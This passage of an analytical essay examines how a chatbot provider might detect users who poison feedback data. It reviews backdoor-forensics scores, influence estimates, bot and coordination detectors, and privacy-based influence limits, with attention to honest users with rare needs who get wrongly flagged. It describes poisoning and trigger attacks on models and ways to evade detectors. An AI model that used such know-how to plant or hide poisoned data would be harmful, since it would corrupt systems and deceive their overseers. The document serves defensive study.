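The second score removed most of the false positives, and the full method missed at most 12.5% of the attackers in any of these tests. In two of the CIFAR-10 tests, the first score alone wrongly flagged 10 of the 80 honest participants. The team had given extra pictures with the attacked label to exactly 10 participants, so the score may well have flagged that entire group.

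Eighty honest participants are too few to measure the very low false-positive rates that a provider with a million accounts would need. Attackers also made up at least 10% of participants in these experiments, because smaller groups hadn't been able to attack effectively.

### Flagging someone when nobody succeeded

Because of the cutoff in the last step, the method will flag somebody whenever any group has a positive average score, even if there was no attack. The combined ratio is a weighted average of the groups' own ratios, so at least one group is always at or below it.

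Something close to this happened in one test. The attackers used a 2 × 2 pixel trigger, and the attack worked on 0.1% of the inputs it targeted. FLForensics missed all 20 attackers and flagged 12.5% of the honest participants. Jia and colleagues reasonably point out that an attack this weak does little damage. But if the provider suspended the flagged accounts, it would suspend ten honest people and no attackers.

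They also describe a check that could prevent some of these errors. If the ratio of s′ to s is between 0.2 and 5 in every remaining group, the server treats the suspect output as an ordinary mistake and flags nobody. The check correctly classified 48 of 50 attacked inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary mistakes.

### Unbalanced data

Jia and colleagues also adapted their method to ordinary training, where one server holds all the data. This version scores each training example as if it were a participant. A chatbot provider could use it because the provider holds the votes itself.

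A test of the two-score method used about 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with very unequal class sizes and a trigger planted in 10% of the images. The attacked label belonged to one of the larger classes. Poison Forensics, GAS with clustering and the first score alone each wrongly flagged about 19% of the clean images. The two-score method wrongly flagged 0.8% of them, or 0.2% when the neutral input was a real photograph with the attacked label.

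Earlier tracing methods may therefore do much worse when classes are unequal. Hammoudeh and Lowd's procedure removed at most 0.5% of the clean data on average in their own tests of GAS. But those tests used different data, and the procedure stopped as soon as the suspect prediction changed.

The result also provides little evidence about rare users. The second score protects images that share a label with the attack, and that label was common here, but the pharmacist votes on something that almost nobody else votes on.

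One of the three attacks in the main experiments, taken from Wang and colleagues, used rare inputs, such as pictures of unripe bananas labelled as cucumbers. FLForensics had few false positives against this attack too, but only the attackers held such pictures. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, the defences rejected honest participants who had correctly labelled rare pictures. A test that included such participants would be much more relevant to the pharmacist's case.

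Jia and colleagues also prove that the second score works, assuming that an honest participant never pushes the model towards the suspect output more than an attacker does. They acknowledge that their assumptions may fail in practice. This one fails for the pharmacist, because he has pushed the model towards a single answer as hard as he can.

### The two scores applied to the three accounts

Chatbot answers don't have labels, so to use two scores on feedback, a provider would have to decide what counts as a neutral input with the same label. For the dialect speaker, the suspect output could be a reply in dialect to a question about housing benefit, and the neutral one a reply in dialect to a question about football. For the pharmacist, the suspect output could be the answer "every 12 hours" for his drug, and the neutral one the same answer for an unrelated drug. For the promoter, the suspect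 output could be naming the brand when asked about back pain, and the neutral one naming it when asked about garden chairs.

The table shows made-up values for each account's influence on the probability of these outputs. The cutoff of 0.2 comes from Jia and colleagues' check for ordinary mistakes.

| Account | Influence on suspect output | Influence on neutral output | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
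| Dialect speaker | +0.10 | +0.08 | 0.80 | Cleared |
| Pharmacist | +0.30 | +0.01 | 0.03 | Flagged |
| Promoter | +0.12 | +0.01 | 0.08 | Flagged |

The second score clears the dialect speaker because her votes make replies in dialect more likely on many subjects. It flags the pharmacist, whose ratio is even lower than the promoter's, because his correction applies to one drug and should have no effect on any other. A good factual correction is usually narrow, so a test that treats narrow influence as suspicious will tend to flag people who correct facts. Anna, the satisfied customer whose log is identical to the promoter's, gets the same scores as the promoter.

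The choice of neutral input can also reverse a result. If the provider tested the dialect speaker on a question in the standard language, her second score might be close to zero, and the test would flag her. If the provider tested the pharmacist on a reworded question about the same drug, his ratio would be close to 1, and the test would clear him. But a reworded question about back pain would also clear the promoter.

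The promoter could also avoid the flag by manipulating feedback on more topics. If he votes up answers that mention the brand in connection with hotels, camping and garden chairs, his second score might rise to +0.05 and his ratio to 0.42. He would then look more innocent even though he had changed more of the model's answers.

Nobody appears to have tested the two-score idea on user feedback. The closest study, by Min and colleagues, used a single score for each preference label and relied on trusted examples. A provider trying the idea would need to test it on feedback from honest experts with narrow knowledge, as well as on planted votes.

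### How reliable are influence estimates for large language models?

Most of these experiments used small image networks, and the largest language model in Hammoudeh and Lowd's tests had 125 million parameters. Usynin and colleagues report that influence functions correlate poorly with the leave-one-out effects they are supposed to estimate, and that the problem seems to get worse in larger and deeper networks. They recommend retraining-based methods where possible, but these take hundreds or thousands of training runs. *Delta-Influence* (2024), which uses influence functions to trace poisoned data, also describes gradient-based estimates as needing less computation but often being less reliable for complex models.

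Chance differences between training runs add to the error. *f-INE* (2025) proposes a way to estimate influence that accounts for this randomness. In one test, it used several methods to find mislabelled photographs in CIFAR-10 and repeated the search over three training runs. The share found had a variance of 0.02 with influence functions and 0.01 with f-INE. Taken literally, these figures mean the share typically differed from its average by about 14 and 10 percentage points, respectively. Three runs are too few to measure this precisely, but an account near the cutoff could easily be flagged after one run and not after another.

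Sindlinger and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations on the pretraining data of large language models didn't explicitly verify that high-scoring examples had the properties relevant to the model's behaviour. When they checked this themselves, the results were mixed, as described earlier. A provider that reads a few of the top-scoring votes and finds them plausible hasn't done this check either.

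A provider should also check whether influence scores work better than simpler methods. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for data attribution on large language models, includes baselines that retrieve training text by wording or similarity. If searching the logs for praise of the mattress brand finds the promoter just as well, the provider doesn't need to compute gradients.

Different attribution methods can also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares several kinds on language models. It warns that a single kind may give an incomplete view of influence, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make. A provider that already suspects an account could do the same in good faith, by trying methods until one ranks the account highest. Choosing the method, the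 quantity to measure and the cutoff before looking at any accounts would help prevent this.

Errors in the estimates matter even more for the two-score test, because it divides one estimate by another. Suppose the dialect speaker's true influences are +0.10 and +0.08, as in the table, but the estimates are +0.16 and +0.02. Her ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.125, and the test flags her as well. The provider could get better estimates by retraining the model several times with and without her votes, but this would be practical for only a few accounts.

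## Evidence about accounts: coordination, history and corroboration

The two-score test flagged the pharmacist along with the promoter because both had pushed the model towards one narrow answer. But a provider usually knows more about an account than its votes. It can see when the user opened the account, which internet connection she uses, and whether other accounts vote at the same time. It can also check a disputed fact or ask her why she voted that way. Such evidence could distinguish between two people whose votes look the same, although each kind makes some innocent people look guilty.

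### Votes that arrive together

If forty accounts vote up the same mattress within five minutes from one office, one person may well control them all. Shared timing and origin can expose a manipulator who spreads his votes over many accounts and whom a ranking by account influence would miss. But the same pattern appears without manipulation when a teacher has thirty pupils rate the chatbot's answers during a lesson, when hostel residents share a connection, or when members of a patients' forum all try the chatbot on the evening someone posts about it.

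Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested whether software can tell disinformation campaigns from legitimate communities on Twitter. They used ten campaigns that Twitter had identified and four legitimate communities: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, security researchers, and a random set of accounts. For each day or week, they linked accounts that had done the same thing, such as posting the same hashtag within a minute of each other. They then trained a classifier on the size and density of the resulting networks.

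When the classifier had been trained on earlier activity from the same campaigns, at least 95% of what it flagged came from a campaign. For campaigns and communities that weren't in its training data, that figure fell to between 28% and 64%, depending on the set-up. Campaigns made up a tenth to a quarter of the training data, probably a far higher share than a chatbot provider would face.

Vargas and colleagues also examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook legitimate activity for a campaign. Three followed public events: the president's State of the Union address, his declaration of a national emergency, and Remembrance Sunday in Britain. On those days the politicians were all reacting to the same news, not conspiring. No event explained the other seven days.

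Even real coordination needn't be dishonest. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that activists may coordinate openly, and that someone can run a single fake account without coordinating with anyone. It adds that researchers can detect coordination well but have had only limited success in telling whether it is authentic. In some of the Twitter communities in *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021), the more coordinated accounts shared less propaganda, and Twitter suspended fewer of them. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) found a group of accounts that posted very similar fundraising appeals for families in Gaza, often within minutes of each other. The study considers the group probably inauthentic, but the timing alone can't show whether the money reached any families.

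Giving feedback at the same time as similar users can help or hurt honest people with rare needs, depending on the defense. Multi-Krum was more likely to accept rare participants when several took part in the same round. A coordination detector might instead flag ten dialect speakers who vote alike one evening as one person with ten accounts.

### New accounts and changing preferences

Account age is worth checking because someone who needs many accounts, or keeps losing them to bans, will often use new ones. But every honest user also starts with a new account, and some open one because they have an unusual question. Vargas and colleagues note that a new account offers little or no history to justify a suspension. An old account can also have little history if its owner, like the pharmacist, rarely votes.

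A longer history lets the provider check whether a user's preferences have stayed the same. The dialect speaker has voted for answers in her dialect for months, which would be a lot of effort for a short campaign. But well-meaning users can also vote inconsistently. A patient with a new diagnosis may start asking about a rare drug and rejecting answers she would have accepted a month earlier, and a family that shares one account may look like a single person who keeps contradicting herself. Consistent votes don't prove good intent either, since the promoter votes for the same brand every time.

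### How often bot detectors mislabel people

Social-media researchers have much more experience judging accounts by their history and behaviour. Many used Botometer, which scores a Twitter account from 0 to 1 on how much it resembles a bot (an account run by software). The score draws on more than a thousand features, including the account's age, its followers, how often it posts, and its language.

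Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested the bot-detection tool Botometer on 4,134 accounts, most of which were easy to identify as human or bot. The humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and many of the bots openly described themselves as bots. They also included accounts that Botometer's makers had labelled by hand. The researchers collected each account's score daily for three months in 2019.

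The tool gave a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human 85% of the time. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, matching an earlier estimate for Twitter, and applied a strict cutoff of 0.76 from a published study. Of the accounts flagged at that cutoff, 41% were human, and the tool missed about 80% of the bots. When the humans were all German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts were human. If only 1% of accounts were bots and the error rates were the same as in the full sample, about 92% of flagged accounts would be human.

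The makers of Botometer replied that some of the German politicians might have partly automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians whom the tool had wrongly flagged and found that only one had done so, by setting her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter too. Most of the others had hardly posted. The tool had apparently mistaken inactivity for automation, which is worrying for users who seldom give feedback. It also tended to misclassify people who post in several languages or through third-party apps, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020).

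*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports that in April 2018, Botometer labelled 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter as bots at the common cutoff of 0.5. By May 2019 this had fallen to 0.4%, possibly because Botometer's makers had added those accounts to the training data as examples of humans. But in the same month, it labelled 12% of Nobel laureates and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots. A provider that corrects its detector whenever a prominent user complains could similarly leave other errors unfixed.

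Gallwitz and Kreil also inspected hundreds of flagged accounts by hand and found no social bots, by which they mean automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion. They might have missed a very good imitation, so this doesn't prove that none existed. But most of the accounts clearly belonged to people who used Twitter in ordinary ways.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser say that version 4 of the tool, released after their tests, performs better and answers some of their criticism, though they think the problems with other languages remain. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* cites an AUC of 0.99 for this version in experiments, but warns that it can still misclassify people. As with the influence scores, precision can be low despite a high AUC when the accounts sought are rare.

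Using a second detector may help less than it seems to. In *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (2022), Botometer classified 25.29% of accounts as bots and Bot Sentinel classified 26.53%. The study treated the similar totals as reassuring, but the tools agreed on only 61.93% of the 2,661 accounts they both judged. If the two shares refer to those same accounts, tools that flagged accounts at random at those rates would have agreed on about 61.6%. The similar totals were no evidence that the tools had flagged the same accounts, though some disagreement is natural because Bot Sentinel looks for a wider range of bad behaviour.

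### Grey sheep and fake profiles

Recommender systems have faced a problem even closer to the provider's. A film website may use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. *Identifying Grey Sheep Users in Collaborative Filtering* uses the name "grey sheep" for people with unusual preferences whom this method serves badly. People also create fake profiles on these websites to promote one product or demote another.

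Fake accounts and honest users with unusual tastes can both look like outliers. *Using Outlier Detection to Identify Grey-Sheep Users in Recommender Systems* (Zheng, 2025) compares twelve general outlier-detection methods as ways to find these honest users. A website that used such a method to catch fake accounts might flag them too.

Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, tested several features for recognizing fakes. One measures how far a profile's ratings depart from the average, giving more weight to items that few people have rated:

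$$\text{WDMA}_u = \frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{i}\frac{\lvert r_{u,i}-\bar r_i\rvert}{l_i^{\,2}}$$

Here n_u is the number of items that user u has rated, r_{u,i} is the user's rating of item i, r̄_i is the item's average rating, and l_i is the number of ratings the item has. If a user gives 5 stars to a film that averages 3, this adds 2/16 to the sum when the film has 4 ratings, but 2/100,000,000, about six million times less, when it has 10,000. The feature works much like influence in the vote-averaging model. It was the second most informative of 13 features for detecting three of the four kinds of promotional attack, but it will also pick out honest users who love obscure films.

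Other features can point in a different direction:

- **Similarity to neighbours.** Fake profiles often resemble their closest neighbours more than real ones do, partly because those neighbours are fakes too. A grey sheep has few close neighbours, so this feature may clear him.
- **Length.** A profile with ratings for most of the catalogue probably doesn't belong to a person, who wouldn't have had time to watch all the films.
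- **A shared target.** Several suspicious profiles that single out the same item are more worrying than one.

Williams found that the general features couldn't reliably separate fake profiles from genuine but eccentric ones, especially when the profiles were short. So he added features that fit known attacks, such as a profile that gives one film the top rating and rates everything else close to average. This is a sensible use of outside knowledge, but it works best against attacks someone has already studied.

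On a public set of film ratings, the resulting detector excluded about 3% of genuine profiles when there was no attack. In a database with 900 genuine profiles, that would be 27 people, three times the number of fakes in a nine-profile attack. Average prediction error rose from 0.7742 to 0.7772 stars, which wasn't statistically significant, and Williams concludes that the detector doesn't significantly harm accuracy. However, the study didn't measure accuracy separately for grey sheep, who probably made up some of the excluded people. Larger attacks led to slightly fewer false positives. Williams attributes this to the fakes making odd ratings more common, so eccentric users stood out less.

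Other researchers have reported worse results. *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* says the detectors of its time had low precision, and *Defending Grey Attacks by Exploiting Wavelet Analysis in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015) says earlier classifiers mistook many genuine profiles for attacks.

### Asking others, checking facts and asking the user

Agreement from independent users is the most natural support for an unusual vote. If a hospital nurse in another city independently rejects the same wrong dosing interval, the pharmacist's correction becomes more credible. Her vote would add less if the pharmacist had asked for it, and nothing if he controlled her account. The provider may therefore see two accounts that agree as corroboration or as coordination, depending on whether it thinks they are independent.

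Some users have no peers who could corroborate their feedback. For example, the only speaker of a dialect on the chatbot isn't less honest than a user with a thousand fellow speakers. A lack of agreement should therefore count against a user only where the provider would expect other people to have voted on the same thing.

Checking the pharmacist's claim against a reference book is better than looking for a second voter who agrees with him, and nobody has to judge him. But the check can give the wrong result for people who know something before it reaches the reference books, or who follow guidance from another country. It doesn't help with the dialect speaker, whose votes express a preference. It also can't catch the promoter if he votes for a true statement, such as that his mattress comes in three sizes.

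Finally, the provider can ask the user for a reason. "It corrected my grammar when I hadn't asked" would explain the dialect speaker's downvote better than a score. But this favours people who write easily and have time to reply. Someone who struggles with the standard language may give a short, clumsy answer, while the promoter can have a chatbot write a moving account of his bad back. Honest people may also misremember, as Wu's experiment with swapped preferences suggests. A reason is more useful if it includes something the provider can check, such as the name of a drug guideline.

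### Combining two pieces of evidence

None of these signs is conclusive, but several together can be. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that an account is manipulating divided by the probability that it isn't. For two signs, E₁ and E₂,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid M)}{P(E_1\mid I)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,M)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,I)}$$

where M means that the account is manipulating, I means that it is innocent, and P(E₁ | M) is the probability of seeing the first sign if the account is manipulating. The last fraction compares how likely the second sign is among accounts that already show the first.

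In the earlier example, a flagged account had a 0.9% chance of manipulating, or odds of about 0.009. Suppose the account also votes in a burst with others, which is 50 times as likely for a manipulator. The odds rise to 0.45, a probability of 31%. If those accounts also share a connection, which is 10 times as likely for a manipulator, and the two signs are independent among manipulators and among other accounts, the odds rise to 4.5, a probability of 82%.

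The same figures are easier to follow as numbers of accounts. Assume that half the manipulators show each sign, and that 1% of innocent users show the first sign and 5% show the second.

| Accounts | Manipulating | Innocent | Share manipulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for influence | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Also vote in a burst | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Also share a connection, if the signs are independent | 22.5 | 5 | 82% |
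| Also share a connection, if the signs have a common cause | 45 | 100 | 31% |

In the last row, the 100 innocent users are pupils in classrooms. Their votes arrive together and they share a connection because they are in the same lesson, so all 100 show the second sign. The 45 manipulators all show it too, because they work from one office, so the sign doesn't help to tell the two groups apart. A provider that multiplied the odds by 10 anyway would believe that 82% of these accounts were manipulating, well above the 33% needed for a ban in the earlier example, and would ban 100 pupils to catch 45 manipulators.

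The second sign could even be evidence against manipulation, though it looks incriminating on its own. If only half of those 45 manipulators used a shared connection, selecting accounts by that sign would leave 22.5 of them and all 100 pupils, and the manipulators' share would fall to 18%.

Similarly, in the study by Vargas and colleagues, the politicians' retweet and hashtag networks were both unusually active on the three days with a public event, because the same speech or ceremony had set off the activity in each. Anyone who treated the two increases as separate warnings would have counted one event twice.

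The influence flag can also share a cause with later evidence. Hardly anyone else votes on the pharmacist's drug, which gives him high influence and explains why nobody has confirmed his correction. If the provider treats the lack of confirmation as a second sign of malice, it counts the drug's rarity twice.

The multipliers of 50 and 10 are invented, and real ones may be much smaller. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's figures imply that bots were about 8 times as likely as humans to score above the cutoff in the full sample, but less than twice as likely in the sample with German politicians. The first multiplier would raise a probability of 0.9% to about 7%, and the second would raise it only to about 1.6%. To estimate its own multipliers, the provider would need accounts it already knows to be manipulating or innocent, including innocent users from classrooms, small communities and shared connections.

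Evidence can also lower the probability that a user is a manipulator. Suppose that probability had reached 31% for the pharmacist, but a reference book then confirmed his dosing interval. If honest corrections of this kind are 20 times as likely to prove correct as a manipulator's, the probability falls to about 2%.

### Privacy and faked evidence

To look for shared connections and synchronized votes, a provider has to store connection records and the exact time of each vote, and link them to what people typed, which for a chatbot may include questions about illness, debt or sex. Users with rare needs have the most to lose because they are easier to identify. If only one pharmacist in a town asks about a certain drug, his prompts and connection records may be enough to name him. A user who writes in a dialect might also have to explain where she comes from to have her votes counted.

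The provider can reduce these harms. It could record only that two accounts share an internet connection, delete the details after a few weeks, and ask for documents only when it is considering a ban. It could also start with checks that reveal nothing about the user, such as looking up the dosing interval. But people who hide their internet connection for privacy will still look odd, because they may share an address with thousands of strangers, some of whom may be manipulators.

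Williams warns that making accounts harder to open, by requiring registration and tests that users are human, drives people away from systems that depend on their ratings, and that an attacker may be able to pay someone cheaply to complete these steps.

A manipulator can fake most of this evidence by waiting for an account to age, voting sensibly on ordinary topics, or having several accounts agree with one another. In Williams's largest simulated attacks, the fake profiles changed the statistics of the whole database so much that the profiles began to look normal. As manipulators learn what a provider treats as signs of innocence, they will show those signs more often, and the signs will become weaker evidence.

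The evidence is still useful. Williams argues that if a detector can catch the most effective attacks, attackers have to use weaker ones, which take more accounts to do the same damage. Evidence is most useful when an honest person already has it and a manipulator would have to spend money or effort to get it. The pharmacist's licence is a good example, but the dialect speaker has no such credential, and a newcomer has no account history. If a provider treats the lack of such proof as suspicious, its checks will work worst for the people who most need a way to clear themselves.

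## Limiting every account's influence without judging intent

A provider that can't find out why people vote could instead limit how much any one account can change the model. The promoter, the pharmacist and the dialect speaker would all face the same limit, and the provider wouldn't have to suspect any of them. But the same limit can harm some users far more than others.

### Capping the number of ratings

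The simplest limit is a cap, under which the provider trains on at most k ratings from each account. Caps can remove a lot of data, because a few people often contribute most of it. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a collection of Enron Corporation emails in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*. The average sender contributed 13.2 records, but the median sender contributed 2 and the busiest 5,049. A cap of ten would leave at most 2 records from half of the senders and at most 10 from the rest. The average would fall to 6 or less, so the cap would remove more than half of the data.

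The team capped the number of records per sender, trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the resulting data, and measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts new text badly. Perplexity was 19.5 with a cap of ten, 19.9 with five and 23.0 with two. Lowering the cap from ten to five did little harm on average, but the average doesn't show whether the model got worse at predicting text from unusual senders.

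The provider also has to choose which ratings to keep. In tests that combined a cap with added noise, keeping each sender's most surprising records worked about as well as keeping the least surprising ones, so a provider that caps ratings may not need to favour predictable ratings.

*Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) describes a way to apply caps to very large datasets, including ones where a record belongs to several people. The method keeps as many records as it can without letting anyone exceed their cap, and it allows a different cap for each person. A provider could therefore give rare users a higher cap, but it would first have to identify them.

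*Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) warns that a strict cap cuts off the tail of the data, which may be the most interesting part. It also notes that enforcing a cap means keeping personal identifiers that the data holder could otherwise delete. If those identifiers are browser cookies, someone who deletes them is counted as a new person and gets a new allowance each time, so a manipulator could delete them deliberately to gain more influence.

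### A dialect with five raters

Suppose the provider accepts at most five votes per account. Ten thousand people vote on a style of pancake recipe. Of these, 9,900 vote three times each and 100 enthusiasts vote fifty times each, and 90% of all the votes are thumbs up. Only five people vote on answers in a certain dialect, but they care about the dialect, so each gives sixty thumbs up. In the vote-averaging model, pretraining counts as 100 earlier votes with an average of 0.2 on each topic.

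| | Pancakes | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | 34,700 | 300 |
| Votes left after the cap | 30,200 | 25 |
| Estimated approval without the cap | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Estimated approval with the cap | 0.90 | 0.36 |

If the model gives an answer only when estimated approval is above 0.5, the cap changes nothing for pancakes but stops all replies in the dialect. The provider has accused nobody, but it has discarded 92% of the dialect speakers' votes. In an earlier example, an influence flag wrongly flagged 8% of dialect speakers' accounts. It is more insulting than the cap, but it would probably leave the group with more influence.

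A cap of 13 would raise the dialect estimate just above 0.5, but a single hostile account could then use its own 13 votes to push it back down to 0.48. Five people are too few to outweigh the model's starting estimate under a tight cap or to resist an attacker under a loose one.

The provider could instead cap each account's share of the votes on a topic, for instance at 1%. This is even harder on small groups. If a topic has five raters, at least one of them must supply 20% or more of the votes. No topic with fewer than 100 raters can meet a 1% limit, however honest the raters are.

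### Clipping contributions to training

A cap limits how many votes an account contributes, but a few votes can still have a large effect. Clipping limits the effect directly. In the version that Chua and colleagues tested, each training step works like this:

1. Draw a random batch of users, and draw some records from each.
2. Average the gradients of each user's records, so that each user contributes one gradient g.
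3. If g is longer than a chosen bound C, shrink it to length C.
4. Average the shrunken gradients over the batch and adjust the model.

The third step replaces g with

$$\hat g = \frac{g}{\max(1,\ \lVert g\rVert / C)}.$$

If C is 1 and a user's gradient has length 4, the formula divides it by 4. A gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is. Clipping limits how hard a user can push the model without changing the direction of the push.

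Because of the averaging in the second step, a person who votes four hundred times has no more influence in one step than a person who votes four times. But clipping most reduces the influence of votes that the model predicts badly, since they have the longest gradients. If the pharmacist's vote has a residual of 0.9 and a pancake voter's has a residual of 0.1, the pharmacist's gradient is nine times as long, other things being equal. If C is set to the length of the pancake voter's gradient, clipping removes eight ninths of the pharmacist's influence and none of the pancake voter's.

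Clipping also limits an account's influence only within each step, so an account that pushes in the same direction at every step can still change the model a lot.

### User-level differential privacy

User-level differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of the whole training process. Researchers developed it to protect secrets, since a model that barely depends on someone's data can't reveal much about it. The same property limits manipulation. A training method M has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if

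$$\Pr[M(D)\in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O] + \delta$$

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ only in one user's data, and for every set of outcomes O. The probabilities come from randomness in the training. To achieve this, developers usually clip each user's contribution and then add random noise to every training step. More noise gives a smaller ε, and δ is a very small allowance for failure.

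Suppose that without the promoter's votes, training has a 10% chance of producing a model that recommends his mattress. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, his votes can raise that chance to at most about 11%. The same limit applies to the pharmacist, because the definition doesn't depend on motives. If the chance of a model that gives the right dosing interval is 10% without his votes, they can raise it to at most about 11%.

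For a group of k people, the limit becomes kε. Five dialect speakers could together raise a 10% chance to at most about 16%, and twenty fake accounts could raise it to about 74%. For a thousand people the formula sets no real limit, so a private model can still learn what large numbers of users want.

The protection depends heavily on ε. Chua and colleagues tested values of 1, 3 and 8. At 8, the factor e^ε is about 3,000, so the definition alone wouldn't stop one account from turning a 10% chance into a certainty. Even at ε = 8, the noise made the model's predictions worse. With ten records per sender, perplexity on the Enron emails rose from 19.5 without noise to 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. On book summaries, where the limit applied to each book, it rose only from 25.6 to 27.0 at ε = 8 and 27.3 at ε = 1.

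Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, studied the same guarantee for preference votes, protecting only the votes and treating the prompts and answers as public. An old way to protect votes is to flip some of them at random. This works badly for someone who votes often, because one ε has to cover all of that person's votes. With ε = 1 and 50 votes, each vote has only a 50.5% chance of being kept as cast, so the recorded votes are nearly random.

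They also give a lower bound on the error of any method with this guarantee when the reward is a weighted sum of d features:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{constant}\times\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{nm}} + \frac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt m\,n\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here n is the number of users and m is the number of votes from each. The first term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the second is the extra error that the guarantee adds. With a hundred times fewer users, the first term grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold. The bound treats all users as one population, but if the model has to learn a dialect from its own speakers, this scaling suggests that the guarantee will add the most error for small groups. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) similarly warns of a major drop in performance when there are few users.

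Removing outliers first can reduce the amount of noise needed. Zhang, Lei and colleagues do this in their method, and so does an algorithm that Chua and colleagues tested. That algorithm checks whether most users' gradients lie close together. If they do, it drops the outliers and adds a little noise to the rest. Otherwise, it stops without a useful result. A provider that chose such a method to avoid singling people out could still exclude the dialect speaker.

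### Private training and rare cases

*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses how clipping and noise affect rare cases. In its theoretical model, every image combines a pattern shared by its whole class with a part that varies from image to image in a way typical of the class. A network can recognize ordinary images by the shared pattern, but it has to memorize the variations to recognize rare ones.

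They derive an upper bound on the error for each kind of image. Both bounds fall as the following quantities rise, and apart from constants they have the same form otherwise:

$$\text{all images:}\quad |S|\,\Lambda\,\lVert u\rVert^2 \;-\; n\sigma\,\lVert u\rVert\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}$$

$$\text{rare images:}\quad L\sqrt{|S|}\,\Lambda\,\lVert A^{\top}A\rVert_F \;-\; n\sigma\,\lVert A\rVert_{\text{op}}\sqrt{d+L^2}$$

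- |S| is the number of training images in the class, and n is the number in all classes.
- u is the shared pattern, and the matrix A describes the variations. The double bars measure their size.
- Λ is the factor by which clipping shrinks what the network learns, and σ is the amount of noise.
- L measures how unusual the rare images are, and d is the number of values in each part of an image.
- δ is here the probability that the bound fails.

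In each line, the first term is what the network learns and the second is what the noise takes away. The noise term for rare images grows with the square root of d (about 32 in the team's artificial data, where d is 1,000), while the noise term for images in general doesn't depend on d directly. The bound for rare images therefore usually worsens faster as the provider adds noise. With enough noise, adding more unusual images no longer improves that bound.

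A worse upper bound doesn't prove that the error is larger, so the experiments matter more. They used networks trained with ε = 8 and a clipping bound of 1. On artificial data with five classes and 500 training images, private training gave nearly perfect accuracy when the shared pattern was strong, but did much worse when it was weak, even if the variations alone were enough for an ordinary network.

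They then ranked the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images by how much each one added to the variation within its class. They call this an influence score, but it doesn't measure an effect on training. Accuracy was clearly lower for unusual images than for typical ones with privacy, but almost the same for both without it.

In the noise experiments by Wang and colleagues, accuracy also fell further on the rare planes. Neither study used language models, and the privacy guarantee in the 2026 study covers only single images. Limiting all of a user's votes together normally takes more noise. These differences don't worry me much, because ε = 8 is a loose privacy setting and rare images fared worse even there.

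### Earning influence

Caps and clipping apply the same limit to an account however useful its votes have been. Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami designed a limit that raters can raise by being informative. They proposed this "influence limiter" in 2007 for websites that recommend things such as films and news. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, summarize how it works for one target, meaning a user or a group of users who all get the same recommendations:

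1. When someone rates an item, the system records how far the rating moves its prediction of what the target will think.
2. If the target later rates the item too, the system checks whether the earlier rating made the prediction better or worse.
3. The rater gains credit for reducing the error and loses credit for increasing it.
4. On the next item, the system shrinks the rater's effect so that the most harm it could do equals the rater's credit plus a small starting allowance, c/n.

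Suppose predictions run from 0 for dislike to 1 for like, every item starts at 0.5, and the error is the squared gap between the prediction and the target's rating. With c = 1 and n = 100, a new rater has an allowance of 0.01. She wants to raise the first prediction to 0.9. If the target disliked the item, that would increase the error by 0.56, so the system lets her raise it only to about 0.51. If the target likes the item, her allowance nearly doubles. If she keeps being right, her eighth rating is the first to have its full effect. With n = 10,000, it would be her fifteenth.

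Each account can do at most c/n of net harm, so an attacker with n fake accounts can do at most c in total. Resnick and Sami call such a system (n, c)-robust. The limit holds regardless of how many raters are honest, under some mild technical assumptions about the attack. It covers only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction, and Resnick and Sami acknowledge that an attacker might use ratings to distort later predictions.

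This protection also makes the system ignore part of what honest newcomers know. Resnick and Sami proved that the influence limiter discards at most O(log(n/c)) of information from each honest rater, so the loss grows no faster than the logarithm of n/c. In a second paper, they proved that every (n, c)-robust system must discard at least that order of information from each honest rater in the worst case. The proof uses attackers who rate at random. A few ratings aren't enough to tell a lucky guesser from someone who knows the subject, so a system that limits lucky guessers must often limit knowledgeable raters too. If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, a robust system has to discard everything that honest raters contribute.

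The loss is a total across all of a rater's votes, so it matters little to someone who rates a thousand items. But the pharmacist may cast only eight votes, and in the example above the first seven would count for less than they should. He also earns credit only if the target later rates the same answers, and few people ask about his drug. If those who do ask wrongly believe in the old dosing interval, he loses credit for being right.

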